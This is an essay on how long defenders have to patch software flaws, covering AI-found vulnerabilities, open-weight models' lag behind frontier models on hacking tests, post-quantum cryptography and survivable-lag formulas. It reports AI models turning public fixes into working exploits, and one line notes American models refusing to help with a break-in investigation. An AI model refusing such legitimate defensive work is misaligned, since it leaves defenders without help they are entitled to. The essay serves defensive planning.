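Some of this delay is sensible. A patch can break other software, so companies test it first and then wait until they can restart their machines. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Testing the update on a few machines first would have caught the fault, but CrowdStrike didn't let customers do that for this kind of update.

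How quickly organizations fix flaws also depends heavily on the software. Cyentia found that organizations fixed half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft software in about 22 days, but took around 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP's business software. Google's browser and Windows can update themselves on most computers, while someone usually has to plan updates to a company's accounting system.

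### Why the internet still works

Attackers can always reach unpatched machines, yet most people can still bank and shop online, partly because attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by November 13, more than twice as many as in all of 2025, and that the share exploited remained at about 1.4%.

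Garrity calculates the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws newly listed as exploited by the number newly published in the same period. Many of the exploited flaws were published in earlier years, so the ratio isn't the chance that a new flaw will be attacked. It was 2.7% in late 2023 and has fallen because publications, including many from AI-assisted searches, have grown faster than attacks. The fall doesn't mean that there are fewer attacks, as Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list rose by 37% in a year.

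Attackers can ignore most flaws because one good way into a system is usually enough. In November 2026, more than 100 flaws became public in OpenEMR, a program that doctors use for patient records. VulnCheck put decoy copies of the program online, and Baines (2026) reports the results in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*. Attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours of their being added to the catalog, but used only one more of the new flaws over the next 23 days. A clinic that hadn't patched those six would still have been open to attack, even though attackers ignored the rest.

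Most attackers also want money, and Verizon attributes 88% of breaches to financial motives. A criminal who locks a company's files needs the company to survive long enough to pay, though 69% of these victims in Verizon's data refused. Such a criminal has little to gain from shutting down a power grid. Most of the remaining breaches were espionage, and spies usually want the systems they are watching to keep running.

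NotPetya showed how much an attacker's motive matters. It used the same exploit as WannaCry, along with other ways of spreading, but its purpose was to destroy data. Although it looked like ransomware, paying didn't bring the files back. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

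Even then, most victims recovered, because they could rebuild their computer systems from backups and new machines. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. But it was lucky that one copy of the directory that controlled access to its network survived. NotPetya had wiped all the others, and this one escaped because a power cut in Ghana had taken its server offline before the attack.

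Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now systematically target backups and the systems needed to restore them, which makes recovery harder. Help Net Security describes one case in which intruders wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage.

Backups also can't undo every kind of harm. A hospital can restore its patient records after an attack, but it can't take back the copies that criminals stole. In June 2024, a ransomware attack stopped a company from processing blood tests for several London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

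Recovery also depends on suppliers that are still working. In the days after NotPetya, Maersk employees bought piles of new laptops from electronics stores near their English office, which was possible because the attack hadn't shut down the stores.

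## Can defenders be given a head start?

WannaCry's victims had two months to install the patch that would have protected them. Some AI researchers want to give defenders a similar head start on purpose. When one company builds a model with a dangerous new ability, attackers may have nothing comparable for a while, and defenders could use that time to prepare.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this period an *adaptation buffer*. In her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she writes that only a few companies can afford to build the first model with a given ability, but better chips and training methods soon make the same ability cheaper. If the ability costs $100 million at first and the cost falls by two-thirds every year, it costs about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four. Governments would need increasingly intrusive controls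 to keep it from spreading. Toner would rather use the buffer to prepare for a world where many people have the ability.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how falling costs let more people reach a given level of ability, but also let the biggest developers go further with the same money. New abilities therefore tend to appear first at a few large companies. Defenders who can use those companies' latest models may have better tools than attackers using last year's. This helps most when a better tool speeds up the slowest part of the defense. It would help much less with a new vaccine, since trials and delivery take far longer than design.

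Training costs can make the buffer look longer than it is, because someone who can't afford to train a model can still download an *open-weight model*, which anyone can run and modify and its maker can't withdraw. The buffer ends for that person when a developer gives away a comparable model.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how society can use a head start to make a harmful use less likely, stop it from causing damage, or limit the consequences. Against ransomware, for example, police can arrest the gang, a hospital can patch its computers, and its staff can practice working from paper records. A hospital that can't patch an old scanner in time could still use the head start to prepare for working without it.

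### Firefox's busy April

Project Glasswing began giving defenders a head start on April 7, 2026. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the project's partners searched their own code with Claude Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic expanded the program in June.

In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. In several hundred tests of whether it could exploit these flaws, the model succeeded with only two, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. Defenders had the advantage because the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but Ben Asher and colleagues doubted that this would last very long.

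Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It had fixed 20–30 a month in 2025 and 60–70 a month in February and March 2026. Mozilla fixed about as many in April as in the previous 12 to 17 months combined.

The 423 bugs included 271 that Mythos Preview had found for one release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41 others. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos, other AI models and older methods.

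The number of fixes is higher than the number of attacks they prevented. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as highly severe, but it doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit a bug. Firefox also has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually needs more than one flaw to take over a computer.

Mozilla had begun preparing before it got Mythos. After fixing a first set of bugs that Anthropic had reported in February, it built a system that used AI models to search for bugs, test them and pass them to engineers, and it could later switch that system to Mythos. More than 100 people contributed code to the April effort, and Firefox updates itself on most computers. Few volunteer projects have any of these advantages.

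### Thousands of reports and few fixes

Anthropic also searched open-source software and reported flaws to the people who maintain it. By early November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) could find only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

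| Status of Anthropic's findings, November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Not in the public ledger | 30,617 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| All findings | 37,966 |

Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September, but the number marked fixed had risen by only 15. Patrick Garrity, a security researcher at VulnCheck, calls these figures damning.

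The ledger misses many fixes, though. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's dashboard, which counted 629 flaws as patched, whether or not the maintainer had replied to the report. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, so about 12% were counted as patched, but many of the reports were only weeks old. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, though KIberblick has its own interest because it runs a rival AI search for flaws.

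Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organizations published about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Many of these were probably fixes, since companies usually publish a flaw in their own product when they release the patch. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Glasswing therefore seems to have helped organizations that control their own code far more than it helped volunteers.

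The delay often began before a maintainer heard about a flaw. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

That moved the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer program used by a huge range of other software, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 that he assessed or published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still undecided. An overworked maintainer can easily use up a head start sorting reports like these.

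Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the program. We can't tell from the count which explanation is right, because attackers ignore most flaws anyway.

### How many months did defenders get?

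The head start lasts until attackers can use a comparable model. Researchers estimate its length by finding the older closed model that the best open-weight model now matches, then counting the months between their release dates.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared leading open-weight models with frontier models in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest were tasks a data analyst might solve, and the hardest needed a specialist with ten years' experience. AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One of these attacks required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

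The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On the short tasks it did about as well as closed models from February, but on the networks it only matched a model from the previous November. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, a US government team, reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which matched the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, released in February.

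AISI tested only a few networks, so it treats the seven-month result as weaker evidence. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI did little to improve the open-weight models' performance, so an attacker who put in more effort might have found that they lagged by less.

The method also measures only past lags, which may not predict future ones when progress is uneven. Suppose the best closed model scores 42 in February and 70 in April, and an open-weight model scores 42 in June. The method puts the open-weight model four months behind. But if open-weight models then gain two points a month, they will need another 14 months to reach 70. AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April.

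In October, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at 6–7 months, this time for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. The estimate used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, combines many tests into one score and adjusts for their difficulty, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. The index depends on which tests go into it, and developers may train their models on similar problems. A single score also hides differences between skills, and an attacker may need only one skill in which an open-weight model is nearly up to date.

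| Measured by | Open-weight model | Matched closed models from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | About January–February 2026 | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.3 had still not caught up with Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's measure. Anthropic tested the same model and was more alarmed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* on September 29 that Glasswing had given defenders a head start but that comparable models "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Anthropic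 has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but others also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

These results can all be right. The head start for writing exploits seems to have lasted four or five months, from April to August, and the one for running a whole attack probably lasted longer. Defenders outside Glasswing benefited much less from either, because they couldn't use Mythos Preview during that time.

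Z.ai also gave defenders a short head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights (the numbers that make up the model) by two weeks. During that time, it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls and let selected security partners use the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model after the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

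Two weeks is long enough to find some flaws and patch a browser, but organizations typically take 43 days to patch a flaw fully. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for free, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. The maintainers of those projects may struggle to keep up, as they did with Anthropic's reports.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to improve security instead. That is a strong argument against relying on restrictions forever, but Glasswing only had to keep the ability scarce long enough for defenders to do something useful.

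Open-weight models are also available to defenders that a restricted program leaves out. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. AISI found open-weight models cheaper to run. One long test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a disagreement about whether this puts defenders on equal terms with attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's point holds for a cloud service that one company can update for everybody, but most hospitals are as slow to change as Papadatos says.

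### When the fix reveals the flaw

A head start gives defenders time to write patches, but attackers can study each patch to learn where the flaw was. It is as if a safe manufacturer wrote to its customers asking them to replace a particular screw. Customers who replace it are safer, but a burglar who sees the letter knows where to look on every safe that still has the old screw.

Attackers used to need scarce expertise and often weeks of work to turn this kind of hint into an exploit, which gave defenders time to install the patch. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested how much of that time was left. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight of 18 flaws that Mozilla had fixed in Firefox. The first took under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Fixes had typically appeared in Firefox's public code 19 days before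 the release that contained them.

The model also produced exploits for eight of 21 Windows flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft keeps the Windows source code secret, but the secrecy gave less protection than one might hope. Xiao and colleagues compared these results with the schedule of a fairly fast Windows update service, which takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the computers it manages and forces a restart on day 11.

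The Firefox experiment tested one component of the browser, without all the protections around it. A working exploit is only part of an attack, because attackers also have to find victims and avoid detection. In June, only Anthropic and its selected partners could use Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's October study, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), removed some of these limits. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours. Visiting a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer.

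The $1,000 figure understates how hard the attacks were to achieve. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic setup. The attacks on the newest versions also needed another flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla patched that flaw on October 27, after the researchers reported it. About $100,000 of similar work on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. Ament and colleagues caution that a stronger model or better instructions might change that.

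Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but attackers can still have time to exploit a bug between the publication of its fix and the next release. Suppose developers publish fixes at random times during the week and each fix goes into the next weekly release. If an attacker needs two days to write an exploit, the exploit will be ready before the release for about 71% of fixes. If the attacker needs 12 hours, it will be ready for about 93%. Developers could avoid this delay by keeping each fix private until they can ship it, although users would still need to install it.

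Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. But Glasswing may have made anyone still running the March 2026 version of Firefox less safe, because attackers can study April's 423 public fixes to find that version's flaws.

Keeping quiet about an unpatched flaw has become riskier too, because another AI model might find it. In November, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that from January 2027 maintainers would usually get 30 days, down from 90, to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic published it. The limit for other flaws will be 45 days.

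Ablon and Bogart's older figures imply that outsiders would find and disclose only about 1.4% of flaws in 90 days. If they instead found 20% of the remaining flaws each month, they would find 20% in 30 days and 49% in 90. The 20% rate is an illustration, but Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common. The 1,654 duplicates in its ledger are consistent with this, though its own searches may have found some of those flaws twice.

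A shorter deadline helps only if it speeds up the fix. If a maintainer can't write a patch in 30 days, attackers will learn of the flaw from its publication while every user is still exposed. Anthropic says it will allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, and will include a suggested patch with its reports where it can. It will also agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of reports.

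### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Defenders have had a much longer head start against quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the kinds of encryption that protect most internet traffic. Nobody is publicly known to have built one that large. NIST, the US standards agency, asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. These include ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which creates digital signatures that prove who sent a message or a piece of software.

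The move to replacement encryption, called *post-quantum cryptography*, has gone quickly on the web because browsers update themselves and a few large companies carry much of the traffic. One of them, Cloudflare, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic on its network already used post-quantum key agreement. Banks, factories and governments have much more old equipment to replace. In 2024 NIST proposed to stop allowing the vulnerable methods after 2035, 41 years after Shor's discovery.

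The long preparation also gave researchers time to find weaknesses in the proposed replacements. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an attack that broke SIKE, a method NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. Few people depended on SIKE, so the discovery did little harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer signature method meant to withstand quantum computers.

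Anthropic published more serious results on November 30, 2026, about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices with extra structure. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems and produced three other sets of results, which support the security of some lattice systems.

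The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers would like. For a problem of size n = 256, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take 2²⁵⁶ steps, while one that needs n^(log₂ n), a typical quasi-polynomial rate, would take 2⁶⁴. The actual attack has different numbers, but the example shows why cryptographers took it seriously.

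A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organizations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. On December 3, NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

Continuing makes sense because the new attack also needs a quantum computer, and a large enough one could break the older encryption anyway, using Shor's method. Organizations can also combine old and new encryption methods so that an attacker has to break both. In 2025 NIST chose HQC, which doesn't depend on lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

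US officials urged a faster switch in the same week for a different reason. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, a December 2026 report by the news site The Record, says their warning came from unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work. The US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't judge how much time is left without the details, but publishing them could help attackers before most organizations have switched.

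Defenders are already too late to protect some data. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them when it finds a way to break the encryption. Switching to a better method tomorrow won't protect the messages the agency has already recorded.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca tests for this by adding the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years the switch will take. If the total exceeds the number of years until someone can break the old encryption, some of the data will be exposed. Suppose a clinic sends genetic test results that should stay private for 40 years, needs eight years to switch, and faces a working quantum computer in 15. An eavesdropper who recorded everything could read all eight years of results in year 15, when even the oldest should have stayed private for another 25 years.

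An organization can replace its digital signatures later than its encryption, because someone who learns to forge signatures in 2041 can't go back and change a software update that a computer installed in 2026. It still has to finish before anyone can forge them. But some satellites and industrial machines have the key for checking updates built into their hardware, so their makers have to choose a signature method that will stay secure for as long as the equipment is in use.

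## How long a lag can be survived?

Mosca's test compares the time a defender needs with the time an attacker needs. *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) proposed the same kind of comparison for break-ins, in which a system is secure if its protection holds for longer than detection and reaction take together (P > D + R).

Schwartau applies the rule to a jewelry store. One hammer blow breaks the window, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and careful robbers assume the police could arrive in two minutes. That gives them 121 seconds, and the owner needs to know how much they can steal in that time.

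The store fails Schwartau's rule but can still survive the robbery if the robbers can't carry off enough in 121 seconds to ruin it. The lag corresponds to D plus R. The *survivable lag* is P plus the time a defender can withstand losses after the protection fails.

In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) looked for real values of P, D and R in a public database of breaches. In the 150 hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time, victims took an average of 198 days to notice. Only four incidents also had exact figures for how soon the intruders began removing data. In all four, they began before the victim noticed. In one, they began after two days and the victim noticed after 15. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that victims of data theft lose most of their time before they begin to respond.

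Fast detection doesn't help if nobody can react. In February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own flight, told ground control, and landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. Farhang and Grossklags note that the Swiss Air Force couldn't escort the plane because it didn't operate before 8 a.m.

How long a defender can wait depends on how the harm grows. The numbers in the next three examples are illustrative, except for one doubling time, which comes from COVID-19.

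### Steady loss

Suppose an army has 1,000 trucks, needs at least 600 to supply its troops, and loses 20 a day. It can spare 400 trucks, so it can last 20 days:

survivable lag = (stock − minimum) ÷ (daily loss − daily replacement)

The army will still have 600 trucks on day 20, so a commander who looks only at the total may think there is plenty of time left. If the fleet were twice as large and the minimum stayed at 600, the army could last 70 days, because it would have 1,400 spare trucks instead of 400.

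Replacements can matter even more. If factories deliver ten trucks a day, the army lasts 40 days. At 18 a day it lasts 200 days, and at 20 a day it can continue for as long as the factories keep delivering. This is partly why the Soviet Union survived losses that would have defeated France.

Losses often shrink as the stock does, because an army with fewer trucks has fewer to lose. If the army loses 2% of its remaining trucks each day instead of a fixed 20, it lasts about 25 days, so the simple formula slightly underestimates how long it can last.

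### Spreading harm

An epidemic or a self-copying program grows by doubling. If *h* is the harm at the start, *K* is the level that would be ruinous, and *T* is the *doubling time*, then:

survivable lag = T × log₂(K/h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to get from *h* to *K*. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases, doubles every three days, and would be ruinous at 1,000,000. That is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings, so the limit is about 40 days.

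If the outbreak doubles every six days instead, the limit is about 80 days. If it starts with 10,000 cases instead of 100, the defender loses about 20 of the 40 days. The same arithmetic explains why people often react late. By day 20 of the original 40, half the time has passed, but there are only about 10,000 cases, 1% of the ruinous number. By day 30 there are about 100,000, still only 10%.

The three-day doubling time is the average for confirmed cases in Europe before governments intervened, as estimated in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021). National estimates ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days, which gives a limit of 29 to 57 days in the example. Much of the early research had put the doubling time at five to seven days, and a government relying on it would have put the limit at 66 to 93 days.

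Countermeasures also take time to work. Pellis and colleagues found that distancing measures typically did not affect case counts for at least nine days, during which cases could grow eightfold. If *K* is the number of patients that would overwhelm the hospitals, the government in the example has to act by about day 31, when it has seen only an eighth of that number. For this reason, Pellis and colleagues consider the growth rate and the delay more useful for timing a response than the better-known reproduction number, which measures how many people each patient infects but not how quickly.

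Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, can leave defenders no time to react. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer or Sapphire attacked servers running Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that it doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. NANOG's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003) reports at least 75,000 victims.

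Starting from one machine, the formula predicts 75,000 infections after about 2.3 minutes. The real worm was slower because, according to Paxson and Moore's slides, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, it followed the simple doubling pattern for only about its first 40 seconds. After that, its copies competed for network capacity and had fewer uninfected machines left to find. Even ten minutes is too short for people to write and install a patch. Microsoft had released one six months earlier, and it protected the machines where it was already installed.

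Defenders have a little more time against slower worms. Code Red infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how fast network operators would have to react to contain a worm like it. According to CAIDA's *Reaction times*, to keep such a worm to 10% of vulnerable machines after a day, operators must react within 25 minutes if they block infected machines by their addresses, or within three hours if they block messages containing the worm's code.

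The limits differ because a list of addresses goes out of date with every new infection, whereas one description of the worm's code can stop all its copies. The lag a defender can survive therefore depends partly on the countermeasure. Patching was far too slow to meet either limit, since it took 16 days to remove the flaw from most computers infected by Code Red.

### Sudden loss

Some attacks could do ruinous harm the first time anyone uses them. For these attacks, *h* is as large as *K*, so there are no doublings left and the survivable lag is zero. A countermeasure that arrives a day after a nuclear strike can't restore the city. Only prevention, deterrence and preparation help.

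Cold War deterrence also depended on time. Schwartau notes that the United States had roughly 18–22 minutes to launch its missiles before Soviet warheads could destroy them. A launch within that time would have satisfied his rule, but it would have protected only America's ability to strike back, not its cities. Missile submarines relaxed the deadline. A submarine that survives the first strike can retaliate hours or days later, so leaders have more time to check whether a warning is a false alarm.

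Preparation can turn a sudden loss into a steady one. Suppose malware wipes all of a company's computers in ten minutes. The company may not survive if it has no backups. But if it has good backups and $40 million in spare cash, and loses $2 million a day while it is closed, it has 20 days to rebuild. Maersk needed about ten days to reinstall its computers after NotPetya.

Many attacks leave some victims much less time to respond than others. A worm can ruin a small firm in seconds, while the economy as a whole has weeks to respond.

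### What a few months' head start is worth

The value of a head start depends on how much work defenders can finish before attackers catch up. Suppose organizations fix half of their open flaws every five months, roughly the half-life Empirical Security found in older data. After *t* months, the share still open is 0.5^(t/5).

The UK's AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. About 57% of the flaws would still be unfixed after four months, and about 38% after seven.

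Newer figures are somewhat better. Besides the median of 87 days for exploited flaws, Poireault gives 107 days for the others. Both come from data collected in February 2026, before the surge of AI-discovered flaws. If fixing continued at a constant rate, the head start would leave these shares open:

| Half-life | Open after four months | Open after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Five months, flaws of all kinds | 57% | 38% |
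| 107 days, flaws with no known attacks | 45% | 25% |
| 87 days, flaws known to be exploited | 38% | 18% |

The 43-day median from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) can't serve as another half-life, because a half-life has to include flaws that weren't fully fixed. A 43-day half-life would leave only 14% of flaws open after four months and 3% after seven, but organizations fully fixed just 26% of the exploited flaws. The median must therefore mainly describe the ones they finished.

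The flaws that are hardest to fix probably stay open even longer than a five-month half-life implies. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms. Between 86% and 97% of their unfixed serious flaws had been open for more than 90 days. If flaws arrived steadily and firms fixed half every five months, only about 66% of the open ones would be that old. The firms probably fix the easy flaws quickly and leave the rest for much longer, though Detectify may also have studied slower firms or different kinds of flaws.

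Abbasi found a similar pattern in data on exploited flaws. After four weeks, 35% of cases were still open. If that share had kept shrinking at the same rate, about 4% would have remained after 12 weeks, but Abbasi describes a persistent 9%, or roughly 47 million cases. Extra months of head start do little to protect machines that nobody plans to fix.

A slow supplier can also leave many customers exposed, and they may have no way to speed up its patching. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of IT service providers surveyed by the EU's cybersecurity agency took more than three months to patch critical systems.

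Defenders can get more out of a head start by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. Attackers use so few flaws that a company with 57% of its flaws still open could be fairly safe, if it has fixed the right ones. Abbasi reports that in 2025 organizations patched 63.7 million cases of a flaw before the government listed it as exploited, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew by 78%, so the share patched in advance fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

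All these calculations are also limited to flaws that already have a patch. Most of the flaws found through Project Glasswing didn't have one yet, so for those the head start must also include time to write the patch.

### What buys the most time?

A defender can shorten the lag or lengthen the survivable lag. The next table compares four ways to gain time in the truck and outbreak examples, which started with limits of 20 and 40 days:

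| Change | Days gained, steady loss | Days gained, spreading harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack five days sooner | 5 | 5 |
| Halve the daily loss, or double the doubling time | 20 | 40 |
| Double the spare trucks, or double the ruinous number of cases | 20 | 3 |
| Have a countermeasure ready that would take 30 days to develop | 30 | 30 |

When losses are steady, doubling reserves gives a defender as much time as halving the losses, but it adds little time when losses keep doubling. If patients double every three days, a country that doubles its hospital capacity gains only three days. That may save many lives, but it leaves little extra time to develop a vaccine.

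Slowing the spread helps more because it increases the time a worm takes to double. Moore, Shannon and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how often each computer can contact new machines. If every computer used this limit, it could slow a worm up to tenfold, though the worm would still grow exponentially. Having ten times as long to react would be very valuable against Code Red, but against Slammer defenders would have less than two hours instead of ten minutes.

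The days saved by faster detection can be the most valuable ones, because a defender who acts early has less harm to deal with. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a simulated outbreak in which officials adjust restrictions according to case counts. When the counts were two days old instead of 14, total cases were 80% lower, and restrictions could be slightly looser on average. Part of the improvement came from officials responding more strongly to each change in the counts, which the newer figures allowed them to do.

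Faster detection can save at most the time that detection takes now. Suppose a defender needs ten days to notice an attack, five to understand it, 25 to make a countermeasure and 20 to deliver it. The lag is 60 days, but the outbreak becomes ruinous after 40. Instant detection would still leave a lag of 50 days. If the countermeasure were already stockpiled, the lag would fall to 35 days, five days under the limit. Slowing the outbreak would also work. If it took twice as long to double in size, the defender could survive a lag of 80 days.

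Ready-made countermeasures can save even more time when development is slow. Barnsley and colleagues estimate that having COVID-19 vaccines sooner would have saved millions of lives. But someone has to guess the threat correctly, as the lack of a Bundibugyo vaccine showed. Masks, backups and spare equipment are less powerful than a vaccine, but they work against more kinds of attack.

Software defenders may have little room to patch faster. runZero quotes Verizon's finding that organizations at their best fix 30–40% of cases involving exploited flaws in the first week. Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, told an audience that patching faster was "impossible" at current volumes, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Pinto recommends reducing what attackers can reach instead. "Impossible" is too strong for software that updates itself, as browsers do, but it may be about right for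 a company that has to test every patch by hand.

The best plan against a spreading threat is therefore usually to prepare as much of the countermeasure as possible beforehand and to slow the spread immediately. Stockpiles should get a larger share of the budget when losses are steady, or when the threat spreads slowly enough for them to matter.

### What the formulas leave out

An enemy can attack the defense itself. In the jewelry store example, the police arrive in two minutes only if the alarm reaches them, and Schwartau mentions that robbers might cut the line first. If nobody notices until morning, the robbers have perhaps ten hours instead of 121 seconds. Attackers who destroy backups or the fuel depots that supply trucks also lengthen the lag, and they reduce the reserve at the same time.

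Several attacks at once can also overwhelm a defense that could handle each one alone. Two attacks that each destroy 20 trucks a day cut the army's limit from 20 days to ten. Two equal outbreaks of the same disease shorten the limit by only three days, because they double the starting number of cases. But if the outbreaks are of different diseases, each may need its own vaccine, and the same laboratories and nurses have to deal with both. A delivery stage that takes 20 days for one vaccine might take 40 for two.

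In Abbasi's software data, the median time to fix a detected case stayed at nine days for four years, but the number of cases still open after four weeks grew from 31 million to 184 million.

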